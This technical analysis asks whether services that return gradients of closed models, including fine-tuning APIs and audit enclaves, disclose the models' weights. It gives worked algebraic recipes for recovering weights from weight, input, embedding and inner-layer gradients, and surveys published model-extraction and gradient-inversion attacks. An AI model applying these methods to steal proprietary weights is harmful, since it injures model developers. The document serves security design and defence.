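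A service that applies gradients privately must also withhold the weights it updates. After one plain gradient step, the old weights minus the new weights equal the learning rate times the gradient, so a user who has both sets of weights can calculate the gradient. Tinker lets users download their trained weights, which is harmless because the base models are public. A service for closed models might have to let users query the trained model but not download it.

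The optimiser needs limits of its own, because an output-only rule does not prevent the leak through weight decay described earlier.

A user who sees only the model's outputs can still learn something about the gradient. Suppose the user trains the two-weight model to increase its output for x = 1, with the loss −y and a learning rate of 0.01. One step moves the weights from (2, 3) to (2.03, 3.02) and the output from 6 to 6.1306. Dividing the increase, about 0.13, by the learning rate gives roughly 13, the squared length of the gradient (3² + 2²). In a large model, measuring an output this way gives the user about one number, while a returned gradient contains one for every trained weight.

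### Similar services

Fireworks uses almost the same arrangement, and its documentation lists the same overhead. Fireworks describes its client software as compatible with Tinker's. Baseten's custom losses also accept only log-probabilities.

The services differ mainly in what they train. Tinker trains only low-rank adapters, while Fireworks also offers full-parameter training on request, which updates the model's original weights. The output-only rule is the same for both kinds of training, but a returned gradient would contain far fewer numbers for an adapter than for the full model.

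OpenAI's fine-tuning interface for its closed models accepts a fixed list of three methods, "supervised", "dpo" (direct preference optimisation) and "reinforcement". OpenAI has also restricted who can use it. In May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and in July it extended the restriction to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

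## What weight gradients of an ordinary loss still reveal

An output-only loss keeps a weight penalty out of the gradient, but the service still calculates every gradient from the model's weights. In the two-weight model, the gradient was the two weights in reverse order. Larger networks have the same weakness, though less obviously. Backpropagation multiplies by the weights at each layer, and a user who sees the numbers before and after a multiplication can often work out the weights.

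### The gradient of one layer

Most of a network's weights are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, called biases:

z = Wh + b

Training adjusts the biases too, so they have gradients of their own. Write δ for the derivative of the loss with respect to z. This is the layer's error signal, with one number for each of the layer's outputs. The chain rule gives three results:

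| Derivative of the loss with respect to | Formula |
|---|---|
| The biases, b | δ |
| The weights, W | δhᵀ |
| The layer's input, h | Wᵀδ |

Adding a small amount to a bias adds the same amount to z, so the bias gradient is δ. The weight in row i and column j multiplies hⱼ and contributes to zᵢ, so its gradient is δᵢhⱼ, and δhᵀ is the matrix of all these products. hⱼ affects every output through column j of W, so its derivative is W₁ⱼδ₁ + W₂ⱼδ₂ + …, which is entry j of Wᵀδ.

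A service that returns the full weight gradient returns the first two rows. Dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching bias gradient gives h. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) shows this in an attack on private training data. The service does not return Wᵀδ directly, but it does return the bias gradients of the layer below, which Wᵀδ determines.

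### Recovering a seven-weight network by division

An example network has one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The user submits x = 2 with a target of 3, and the loss is half the squared error.

| | Secret values | Gradient the service returns |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | (1, −0.5) | (−2.0, 1.0) |
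| Hidden biases | (−0.5, 2) | (−1.0, 0.5) |
| Output weights | (2, −1) | (−0.75, −0.5) |
| Output bias | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both hidden units are positive for this input, so ReLU passes the error signal back unchanged. The hidden-bias gradients are therefore the output weights times the output-bias gradient, and division recovers the output weights:

−1.0 / −0.5 = 2 and 0.5 / −0.5 = −1

Recovering the other weights takes a few more steps. Dividing the output-weight gradients by −0.5 gives the hidden units' values, (1.5, 1). For this loss the error signal is the output minus the target, so the output was 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the output bias is 2.5 − 2(1.5) + 1 = 0.5. A second request with x = 3 gives hidden values of (2.5, 0.5). Raising x by 1 raised the first hidden unit by 1 and lowered the second by 0.5, so the hidden weights are (1, −0.5). Subtracting each weight times x from the hidden values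 gives the hidden biases, so two requests with an ordinary loss disclose all seven weights and biases.

When a hidden unit is negative for an input, its gradient is zero, so the user learns nothing about it until they find an input that activates it.

The gradient also lets the user distinguish between networks that no number of ordinary queries could tell apart. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that, for most ReLU networks, outputs determine the weights only up to the order of the units and the kind of rescaling seen in the two-weight model. In this network, doubling the first hidden unit's weight and bias and halving its output weight leaves every output unchanged, but the smaller output weight changes the first hidden-bias gradient from −1.0 to −0.5.

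### Wider and deeper networks

If the layer above has several outputs, a hidden unit receives the sum of several signals and one division is not enough. Suppose it has two outputs, and the weights from one hidden unit to them are (2, 3). An example with error signals (−0.5, 1) gives the unit a bias gradient of −0.5(2) + 1(3) = 2. An example with error signals (1, 1) gives 5. The user solves

−0.5w₁ + w₂ = 2
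w₁ + w₂ = 5

and finds w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3.

With m outputs, each hidden unit has m unknown weights, so the user needs m examples whose error signals are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The unit must be active in all of them. Put the error signals side by side as the columns of a matrix D and the hidden units' bias gradients as the columns of S. Then

WᵀD = S, so Wᵀ = SD⁻¹

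If every hidden unit is active on every example, the user can recover the whole matrix from m examples, however many hidden units there are. If each unit is active on about half the examples, the user needs roughly 2m. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer takes 4,096 independent examples in the best case.

The user can use the same examples for every layer, because each response includes the bias gradients of the whole network. The user can also solve for each layer separately, so an error in one layer's weights does not spread to the next. The first layer has no biases below it, but the user knows its input and can recover the layer's values by division. Solving for its weights and biases takes one more independent example than there are inputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) uses a similar step in an attack based on outputs, finding the second layer of a two-layer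 network by least squares once the first is known.

The output layer of a classifier or language model is a small exception. Its probabilities add up to 1, so the error signals for any loss computed from them add up to zero, and at most m − 1 are independent. The user recovers the output weights except for a constant added to all the weights from the same hidden unit. Adding this constant doesn't change the probabilities.

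Fixing the loss does not prevent any of this, because the user can vary the error signals by changing the examples and their targets. Returning only the bias gradients does not prevent it either, because the equation for W uses only those gradients, although it does reduce the numbers returned for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer from 16.8 million to 4,096.

Rounding can cause more trouble. If the two examples above had error signals of (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the bias gradients would be 5 and 5.03. Rounding 5.03 to 5.0 would change the answer from (2, 3) to (5, 0). *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (2020) describes the same instability in attacks that solve for training data, where coefficients near zero can send the solution to infinity. A user who chooses the examples can reduce the problem by picking ones with large and very different error signals and collecting more equations than necessary.

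### What makes transformers harder

This derivation applies to plain networks with biases. Today's language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, where tokens exchange information, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Several features of this design interfere with the simple method.

Many recent language models have no biases in their linear layers. The service then returns δhᵀ but not δ. If the weight gradient is

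(2, 4)
(3, 6)

then δ could be (2, 3) with h = (1, 2), or (1, 1.5) with h = (2, 4). The user knows both lists up to a scale factor that differs from example to example. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) gives a formula for h that needs no bias gradient, but it requires the signal from the next layer and the slope of the activation function. Extra examples may also make up for the missing scale. In a layer with at least as many inputs as outputs, and with every unit active, counting equations suggests that m + 1 examples determine W up to one overall factor.

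What a user can calculate also depends on the activation function. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) includes a table showing how to calculate the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh from their outputs. But transformers commonly use GELU or SiLU, which dip below zero and rise again, so some outputs correspond to two different slopes.

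Normalisation layers rescale each token's activations to a standard size. In the backward pass, they divide the error signal by the activations' original size, which the user does not know, and remove part of the signal. But if a normalisation layer has a learned bias, the gradient of that bias also reveals information, because it is itself an error signal.

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. The backward signal that reaches the layer below is then Wᵀδ plus a signal that skipped the layer. The user can separate the two if each block ends with a bias, because the gradients of those biases give the total signal between blocks, and the user can subtract one total from the next. Without such biases, separating them is much less direct.

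The gradient is also a sum over tokens:

δ₁h₁ᵀ + δ₂h₂ᵀ + … + δₖhₖᵀ

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives a weighted average of the inputs. *ARES* (2026) derives this result for batches of examples. A user could avoid the averaging by submitting a prompt of one token. But one token can only attend to itself, so the weights that determine which tokens attend to which would have zero gradient. To recover those weights, the user would need prompts of at least two tokens, which would bring back the averaging.

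These complications replace simple linear equations with harder ones, but the gradient still contains information about the weights. The gradient of a model with n weights contains n numbers, so two examples give the user 2n equations in n unknowns. Some equations will be redundant, and solving billions of them may be impractical, but neither difficulty guarantees that the weights are safe.

Low-rank adapters reduce the size of the response much more than they reduce this risk. For a layer that computes (W + BA)h, the gradient with respect to B is δ(Ah)ᵀ and the gradient with respect to A is Bᵀδhᵀ. With a one-token prompt, once B is no longer zero, the user can recover the full vectors δ and h from these gradients, up to scale. The service's responses therefore still include the error signals on either side of the frozen matrix W.

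### Demonstrations so far

No known published work has recovered a modern language model's weights from its weight gradients. This is weak evidence of safety, because closed models have no gradient interface to attack and the weights of open models are already public.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) does treat gradients as a route to the parameters. It defines the attack as a search for substitute weights θ′ whose gradients match the target's:

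minimise over θ′ the distance between ∇L(θ, x) and ∇L(θ′, x)

This formulation avoids solving the layers one by one, but it describes an aim and does not show that the search would succeed on a large model.

*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment with secret weights. In split federated learning, participants hold a network's early layers and a server keeps the later ones. Participants send the server activations and labels, and it returns the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, but no predictions. The target was VGG-11, an image classifier with 91.89 per cent accuracy on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. With five layers hidden on the server, an attacker could train a substitute to more than 90 per cent accuracy, or to about 85 per cent without any of the original training data.

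The result is weaker evidence about gradients than it first appears. The substitute behaves like the original but does not have the same weights. One of the most effective of the five attacks used no gradients, only the known early layers and some training data. When the server held many layers, the attacks failed badly. Li and his co-authors also found that gradients were less useful while the server's layers were still changing, which would not be a problem with a frozen model behind a gradient interface. Their server returned gradients with respect to a layer's input, whereas a full weight gradient contains separate information about every layer.

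That difference matters because attacks that use outputs have had trouble getting past the last layer. An attack by Carlini and others recovered the final layer of production language models from ordinary queries, up to a change of coordinates. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that the failure to go deeper comes from what outputs allow an attacker to observe and is "not a missing trick". Weight gradients give an attacker direct information about the layers below, so they remove at least that obstacle.

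Work on small models suggests how much internal information helps weight extraction. In *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), hidden activations allowed essentially exact reconstruction of a small stack of attention layers from nine inputs, compared with about 31 from final outputs alone. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports high recovery of feed-forward weights in four-block transformers, where the feed-forward layer was only 128 units wide and the attacker could query it directly, after the normalisation step. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its experiments "assisted extraction" because several stages read gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. An interface that returned full weight gradients would provide some of that assistance.

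The layer algebra also shows how the reconstruction Casper and colleagues warned of could work when a service releases products of weights and activations. If the service returns each product Wᵢⱼhⱼ, the user can get hⱼ from a weight gradient and divide the product by it to recover Wᵢⱼ. If it returns only the sum z, the user must instead solve a set of linear equations for the weights. Releasing both gradients and these outputs can therefore disclose a layer, even if releasing either alone looks tolerable.

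Casper's group holds that a small subset of weights poses little risk. This is reasonable for a scattered sample, which would leave almost all of the model unknown, but a complete layer might be more useful than its size suggests. In a network without biases, a user who knows W and δ can calculate Wᵀδ, the signal that the missing bias gradient would have helped to reveal.

Charnock and colleagues support their warning partly with evidence about other kinds of access. They cite Carlini's attack to show that embedding layers can be recovered, but that attack needs neither activations nor gradients.

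### The reverse problem in federated learning

Most research on leaks from gradients concerns private training data. In federated learning, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each calculates a gradient on their own device and sends it to a central server. The server knows the weights and tries to recover the data. A gradient interface reverses this problem, because its user knows the data and may try to recover the weights.

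| | Federated learning | Gradient interface |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Attacker knows them | Secret |
| Data | Secret | Attacker chooses it |
| Gradients available | Those that participants send | As many as the service allows |

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) recovered images and text by starting from random data and adjusting it until its gradient matched the real one. The survey's formula for extracting weights uses the same search to find weights instead of data. Eltaras et al. use algebra to calculate Wᵀδ from W, which they know, and δ, which they read from the bias gradient. A user who can read δ and Wᵀδ can reverse this calculation to solve for W.

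Boenisch and colleagues show that individual examples can be recovered even when their gradients are combined in a batch. If a ReLU unit is active for only one example, its gradient comes from that example alone, and dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers the example exactly. In a test on film reviews with a randomly initialised model, a server that only observed the gradients recovered 90 per cent of the reviews in batches of 20 and 25 per cent in batches of 100. For batches of 100, a dishonest server could raise this to 65 per cent by sending out "trap weights", which make most units respond to very few examples.

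Later attacks work on transformers. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovers text from gradients combined over batches of 16 long sequences, more accurately than earlier methods. *MineGrad* (2026) needs only the gradients of low-rank adapters. In tests on four versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa, it recovered at least 93 per cent of the tokens on every dataset when normalisation layers and word embeddings were also trained.

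Normalisation, residual connections and sums over tokens have therefore not kept training data private, but they may still protect weights. An attacker trying to recover training data holds the model, so they can run it on a guess and check the result, and each token comes from a finite vocabulary. *TIGER* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, DAGER, depends on this. An attacker trying to recover weights has no finite list of candidates and no model to test them on.

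Users of a gradient interface do have more control over the gradients. They don't need trap weights to isolate an example, because they can submit one at a time. If the service averages over a minimum batch size, they can fill the batch with copies of the same example, and the average will equal that example's gradient.

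## Returning gradients with respect to inputs only

A service can refuse to return weight gradients and instead return only the gradient of the loss with respect to the user's input. In the earlier example of a seven-billion-weight model, the input gradient for a 100-token prompt contains 409,600 numbers and takes up about 0.8 MB at 16 bits per number, compared with 14 GB for the weight gradient.

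However, about 17,000 of these small responses together contain as many numbers as the model has weights. The response grows with the prompt, so 18 prompts of 100,000 tokens would produce as many. Whether those numbers disclose the weights depends on the loss.

### Why the loss must still be output-only

The squared-norm loss yields only zeros here. But a user who can refer to the weights only has to multiply them by the input:

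L(x) = x · θ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + xₙθₙ

The derivative with respect to x₁ is θ₁, and the same holds for every other entry, so

∇ₓL = θ

For the three-weight model, the service returns (0.3, −1.2, 2.0) whatever x is. A real input has fewer entries than the model has weights, so the user would extract the weights in slices. At 409,600 weights per request, the seven-billion-weight model would require about 17,100 requests. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, because a derivative with respect to x already treats them as constants.

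The service therefore also needs the output-only rule. It can safely let the formula include the input, for instance to penalise large changes to an image, because that only adds a term the user could calculate without the service. By the chain rule, the rest of the gradient is a weighted sum of the outputs' gradients with respect to the input.

Input gradients depend only on how the outputs respond to the input. In the two-weight model y = abx, the input gradient of the output is ab, which is 6 for weights of (2, 3) and also for (1, 6), whereas the weight gradients at x = 1 are (3, 2) and (6, 1). Functionally equivalent models, which give the same output for every input, have the same input gradients. A user therefore can't tell them apart and can at most recover a functionally equivalent copy, which is just as useful to a thief as the original.

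### Linear models

A linear model, f(x) = Wx, gives up one row of its matrix per query. Take a model with three inputs and two outputs:

W =
(2, −1, 0.5)
(1, 3, −2)

If the loss is the first output, the input gradient is the first row of the weight matrix, (2, −1, 0.5), and if it is the second, the gradient is the second row, (1, 3, −2). An ordinary query with x = (1, 0, 0) returns the first column, (2, 1). Most classifiers have many more inputs than outputs, so reading the matrix by rows takes fewer queries. With 784 inputs and one output, a user needs 784 ordinary queries or one gradient to recover the weights.

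Converting the output to a probability does not hide the weights. Smitha Milli and colleagues point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that if f is the sigmoid of w · x, its gradient with respect to x is f(1 − f)w. A user who sees an output of 0.8 can divide the gradient by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to recover w.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Milli and colleagues also give an algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks. With k hidden units and no biases, the network computes

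f(x) = w₁ max(A₁ · x, 0) + … + wₖ max(Aₖ · x, 0)

Each Aᵢ is the list of weights going into a hidden unit, and wᵢ is the weight coming out. An inactive unit contributes nothing, so the input gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active units. This gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, then jumps by that unit's wᵢAᵢ.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, with A₁ = (0.6, 0.8), w₁ = 5, A₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and w₂ = −5. A user who moves along a line through the input space sees the following.

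| Input | Active units | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | Unit 2 | (−4, 3) |
| (1, 0) | Both | (−1, 7) |
| (1, 2) | Unit 1 | (3, 4) |

Subtracting each gradient from the next gives (3, 4) and (4, −3). The first is w₁A₁, and the second is −w₂A₂, with its sign reversed because unit 2 switched off. The user cannot see which units are active, so at this stage every recovered list has an unknown sign.

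Output values settle the signs. The outputs at (1, 0) and (1, 1) are −1 and 6, and the outputs at (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) are both 0. Only one combination of the recovered lists fits all four:

f(x) = max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0) − max(4x₁ − 3x₂, 0)

This is the original network with 5 multiplied into the hidden weights.

In a larger network, the user does not know where the units switch, so the algorithm runs a binary search along a random line. At each step, it compares the gradients at the ends and middle of an interval and keeps a half in which the gradient changes. When the interval is short enough, it almost certainly contains a single switch. The algorithm repeats the search for each hidden unit and then solves 2k equations for the signs.

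With high probability this takes on the order of k log k queries, regardless of the number of inputs. No method could use far fewer queries. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden units has 100,480 weights, and each gradient contains 784 numbers, so collecting as many numbers as there are weights takes at least 129 gradients. With ordinary queries, the number needed grows with the number of inputs times the number of hidden units.

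The proof assumes that the hidden units' weight lists are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

### Experiments on image classifiers

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method without a guarantee. They trained a substitute model to match both the target's outputs and its input gradients, and compared it with a substitute trained on outputs alone.

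| Target | Accuracy reached | Queries with gradients | Queries without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 10 | 1,000 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 75% | About a tenth as many | – |

Copying the small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. When the attacker had no real images and sent random noise, 10 gradient queries still produced a digit classifier with 84 per cent accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71 per cent. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered copies of the image made practically no difference.

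Part of the advantage is that a gradient contains more numbers than an ordinary prediction. Ten gradients with respect to a 784-pixel image contain at least 7,840 values, while 1,000 ordinary queries to a ten-class model return 10,000 probabilities. The two methods therefore return similar amounts of data despite a hundredfold difference in queries, so a developer who limits only the number of queries would underestimate what a gradient service discloses.

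The advantage also shrank on bigger networks, and gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to imitate a VGG-11. These experiments measured accuracy, so they do not show that anyone recovered the weights of a large classifier.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use model explanations, describes raw gradients as potential "near-parameter oracles". It reports a later attack, MEGEX, in which the attacker has no training data. On CIFAR-10, MEGEX reached 81.13 per cent accuracy with 2.5 million gradient queries, compared with 20 million queries for a method that estimated gradients from outputs. The survey adds that query counts this large do not show that every gradient service is easy to exploit.

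### Extracting ReLU networks from outputs alone

A user who sees precise outputs can estimate input gradients without a gradient interface. They raise one input by a tiny amount s, subtract the old output from the new one and divide by s. Estimating the full gradient of a model with 784 inputs and one output this way takes 785 queries.

Matthew Jagielski and colleagues turned this into a working attack on networks with one hidden layer in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. The attack needed outputs at 64-bit precision. For a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 99.98 per cent of test images after about 1.2 million queries. Most of the trouble with larger networks came from errors in roughly one in 10,000 gradient estimates. Each error made a recovered bias wrong, which can affect every prediction. The researchers reduced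 the damage by keeping the recovered hidden weights and correcting the rest through training. A service that returned exact input gradients would remove these estimation errors.

Deeper networks are harder because the attacker cannot directly choose what reaches the later layers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recover one layer at a time in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They find inputs at which a single unit is on the point of switching on or off, measure how the slope of the output changes there, and work out the unit's weights. Once they have recovered a whole layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat the next layer as if it were the first. They assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers, can submit any input and sees full 64-bit outputs. The only assumption they consider fundamental is that the activation function is piecewise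 linear, as ReLU is.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) removed the need to know the layers in advance. The attack tries layer sizes of one unit, then two, and so on, and checks each size by partly running the extraction. If the size is too high by three, for example, the weight lists recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. Another test looks for a pair of equal outputs that appears only when the size is right. The attack recovered the architecture of every network tested, although in three runs the researchers supplied the correct signs of the weights instead of recovering them.

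| Attack | Network | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, with training | One hidden layer | 400,000 | 4.8 million |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | One hidden layer of 128 units | 100,480 | 3.0 million |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Three hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 units | 1,110 | 230,000 |
| Shen and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 64 units | About 55,000 | 8.4 million |

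The largest copy, with 400,000 parameters, agreed with its original on 99.31 per cent of test images. The two-layer network in the last row took 44 minutes on one server.

A language model with 70 billion weights is 175,000 times larger than the largest network in the table. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) lists four obstacles besides size: language models take tokens as inputs, so an attacker cannot make small changes to an input; they use activation functions other than ReLU; they contain attention, normalisation and residual connections; and their services return outputs at limited precision.

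An input-gradient service would remove the first of those four obstacles, and possibly the last if it returned precise gradients. The model's size and structure would remain obstacles, though cryptographers are working on attacks that handle more kinds of structure. Shen and colleagues cite attacks presented at CRYPTO 2026 on convolutional networks and on networks with non-linear activations, but they leave more complex architectures for future work.

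### One-hot gradients and the embedding matrix

For a language model, the service must decide what counts as the input. One option is to represent each token as a one-hot list, x, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token actually in the prompt is 1 and the rest are 0. The model converts this list into the token's embedding, e, using an embedding matrix E that has one row per token:

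e = Eᵀx

Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to e. Entry j of the embedding is x₁E₁ⱼ + x₂E₂ⱼ + …, so raising xᵢ slightly changes it by Eᵢⱼ times as much. Adding up the effects through every entry of the embedding gives

∂L/∂xᵢ = Eᵢ₁g₁ + Eᵢ₂g₂ + …

The whole one-hot gradient is therefore Eg, which has one number per vocabulary token. Researchers use these numbers to estimate which substitutions would lower the loss.

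In one example, a vocabulary has four tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The user receives Eg but cannot see g.

| g (secret) | Eg (returned) |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The third response is the first minus the second. Every further response will also be a combination of the first two, so the user can tell that the model's width (the length of its embeddings) is 2.

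The user also learns most of E. Using the first two responses as columns gives each token a pair of numbers: (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). The third pair is the sum of the first two, just as the third embedding is the sum of the first two. The fourth is twice the first minus the second, again as in E. But the first two embeddings have equal lengths and are at right angles, while (3, 1) and (1, 2) are neither. In general, d independent responses from a model of width d form the matrix

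M = EG

where G is an unknown invertible matrix whose columns are the values of g. The user has E up to that matrix.

The smallest LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its embedding matrix contains 131 million weights, about 2 per cent of the model. G leaves 16.8 million numbers undetermined. The service returns one list per token position, so a single prompt of slightly more than 4,096 tokens could provide enough lists if the values of g are linearly independent. With prompts of 100 tokens each, the user would need at least 41 prompts.

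### The same argument applied to outputs

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the output end of the model. A language model multiplies a list of activations, h, by an output matrix W to produce logits, the scores it converts to probabilities. Each list of logits has one entry per vocabulary token, but because every list equals Wh for some h, the lists can vary in only as many independent directions as h has entries.

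Rounding makes every list slightly different, so the researchers used singular values, which measure how far a set of lists extends in each direction. These values drop sharply after the true width. On five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768 and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

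OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let users add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a reference token, and so reconstructed the full lists of logits.

| Model | Width | Cost of width | Cost of output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
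| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the extractions and confirmed the widths. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices matched the real ones with an average error below 0.001, after allowing for the unknown invertible matrix. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

A service that returned one-hot gradients would give users complete lists without this reconstruction. Measuring ada's width took up to two million queries, but just over 1,024 independent one-hot gradients would be enough. These gradients disclose the input embedding matrix rather than the output matrix, though some models use the same matrix for both.

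Returning only part of each list gives limited protection. Carlini and colleagues note that the rank argument works on any subset of tokens larger than the width. A service could hide the width of a 4,096-wide model by returning entries for 1,000 tokens, but only if users could not request a different 1,000 for the same prompt and combine the results.

Neither calculation gives the user a working model, and Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. A developer might be willing to disclose an embedding matrix, but should know that returning one-hot gradients does so.

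### Gradients at the embedding vectors

The service can instead return g, the gradient at each token's embedding. For LLaMA's smallest model, this is 4,096 numbers per token instead of 32,000. The length of g reveals the model's width, but the response no longer contains the embedding matrix E as a factor, so the rank argument does not recover it.

This limits the user, who needs E to calculate Eg and rank possible word substitutions. The service could do that ranking itself and return only the best candidates.

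The service must also choose which inputs to accept. If users can submit only tokens, they get gradients only at points that correspond to text. Accepting any embedding vector would let them vary the input continuously between tokens, as the attacks on ReLU networks require. To let users adjust a prompt continuously without seeing its embeddings, the service could accept an offset and add it to them internally. But a user might then search for the offset that makes one token behave exactly like another, which would be the difference between their embeddings in the model's own coordinates.

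No known published attack recovers a large language model's weights from gradients at its embeddings. These gradients are the least revealing form of full input gradient, but nobody has had a closed model to test such an attack on.

### Access to inner layers

Interpretability researchers often want to treat an inner layer as the input or the output. Allowing this can turn a protected model back into a series of linear models. If a layer computes z = Wh + b and a researcher chooses the first entry of z as the loss, the gradient with respect to h is the first row of W.

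Recovering a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take 4,096 such requests with one-token prompts. Linear layers process each token separately, so a user with a 4,096-token prompt could ask for a different row at each position and get the whole matrix in one request. The output-only rule does not prevent this if the service counts z as an output.

Letting users choose the error signal at z has the same effect, since the signal (1, 0, 0, …) also produces the first row of W. If users can only read gradients at inner layers, with an ordinary loss on the final output, they receive the error signal δ at z and Wᵀδ at h. With enough independent pairs, they can solve for W, as they could with weight gradients. They no longer need bias gradients, which many language models lack.

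A service could allow access only at the boundaries between transformer blocks, so that no request isolates a single matrix. The user would still have direct access to each block. Milli's algorithm does not apply to a typical feed-forward layer, which has more hidden units than inputs and a smooth activation function, but the curvature attack on small transformers needed this kind of direct access to feed-forward layers.

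### Pour Demain's audit architecture

Pour Demain, a Brussels AI policy think tank, has proposed a system in which auditors could use input gradients without receiving the weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written on behalf of Tinfoil, the company whose secure enclaves Pour Demain used. The developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the tests, and both agree on the code that will run. The auditor receives only the results, subject to controls on what data can leave.

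The proposed tools provide "limited white box access", with which auditors could capture activations, change them (steering), study which specialised parts of a model process each token, and compute input gradients. Pour Demain tested part of this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies activations as the model runs. With the tool attached, the model ran about a third slower inside an enclave than outside one. McCann-Sayles and Verma report no timings for gradients, which also require a backward pass.

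Steering and capturing activations could also disclose weights in this design. Suppose an auditor can steer the activations h entering a linear layer with weights W and capture the output z. Adding 1 to the first entry of h changes z by the first column of W, so the auditor can recover that column by subtracting one capture from another, without any gradient. The risk depends on where in the model auditors can steer and capture activations.

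A closely related proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, includes a standard interface meant to expose "analytical signals without revealing raw parameters", along with export controls that limit extraction. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but says developers still need to build and test the interface. An interface that offered both steering and capture would have to prevent auditors from steering on one side of a matrix and capturing on the other, or limit exports so tightly that auditors could extract only a few columns.

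## Returning sums, scores or noisy gradients

A service can also compute the full weight gradient and return only a summary of it. A summary is enough for some research, such as work that uses influence scores, which estimate how much one training example affected a model's answer. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, the possible summaries vary widely in size.

| What the service returns | Numbers in the answer | Size |
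|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 70 billion | 140 GB |
| Average gradient over a batch of examples | 70 billion | 140 GB |
| Clipped gradient with added noise | 70 billion | 140 GB |
| Norm (length) of the gradient for each of 500 weight matrices | 500 | 2 kB |
| Dot product of two examples' gradients | 1 | 4 bytes |

A batch-averaged or noisy gradient has as many numbers as the original gradient, so returning it protects the model only if those numbers contain less information about the weights. A norm or dot product is a single number, so returning it instead limits how much data leaves the service.

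### Batch averages

Averaging mixes the gradients of different examples, but a weight penalty is the same for every example and comes through unchanged. If the B examples have data gradients g₁ to g_B and the loss includes the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², the service returns

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)/B + λθ

Take the three-weight model, θ = (0.3, −1.2, 2.0), with two examples and λ = 0.01.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Average |
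|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0.4, −0.5) | (0.1, 0.1, −0.2) |
| With the penalty | (0.503, −0.212, 0.12) | (−0.297, 0.388, −0.48) | (0.103, 0.088, −0.18) |

The two averages differ by (0.003, −0.012, 0.02), which is λθ. A larger batch can make the weights easier to see, because averaging partly cancels the data gradients but not the penalty's gradient.

Averaging over several users' requests doesn't help either. If only one user in a thousand adds a penalty, the average divides it by a thousand, but that user can make λ a thousand times larger to compensate.

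### Norms and dot products

Returning only the gradient's norm stops the squared-norm loss from disclosing the weights. But a user who can refer to individual weights can write the loss ½θᵢ², whose gradient is θᵢ in position i and zero everywhere else. The norm of that gradient is |θᵢ|.

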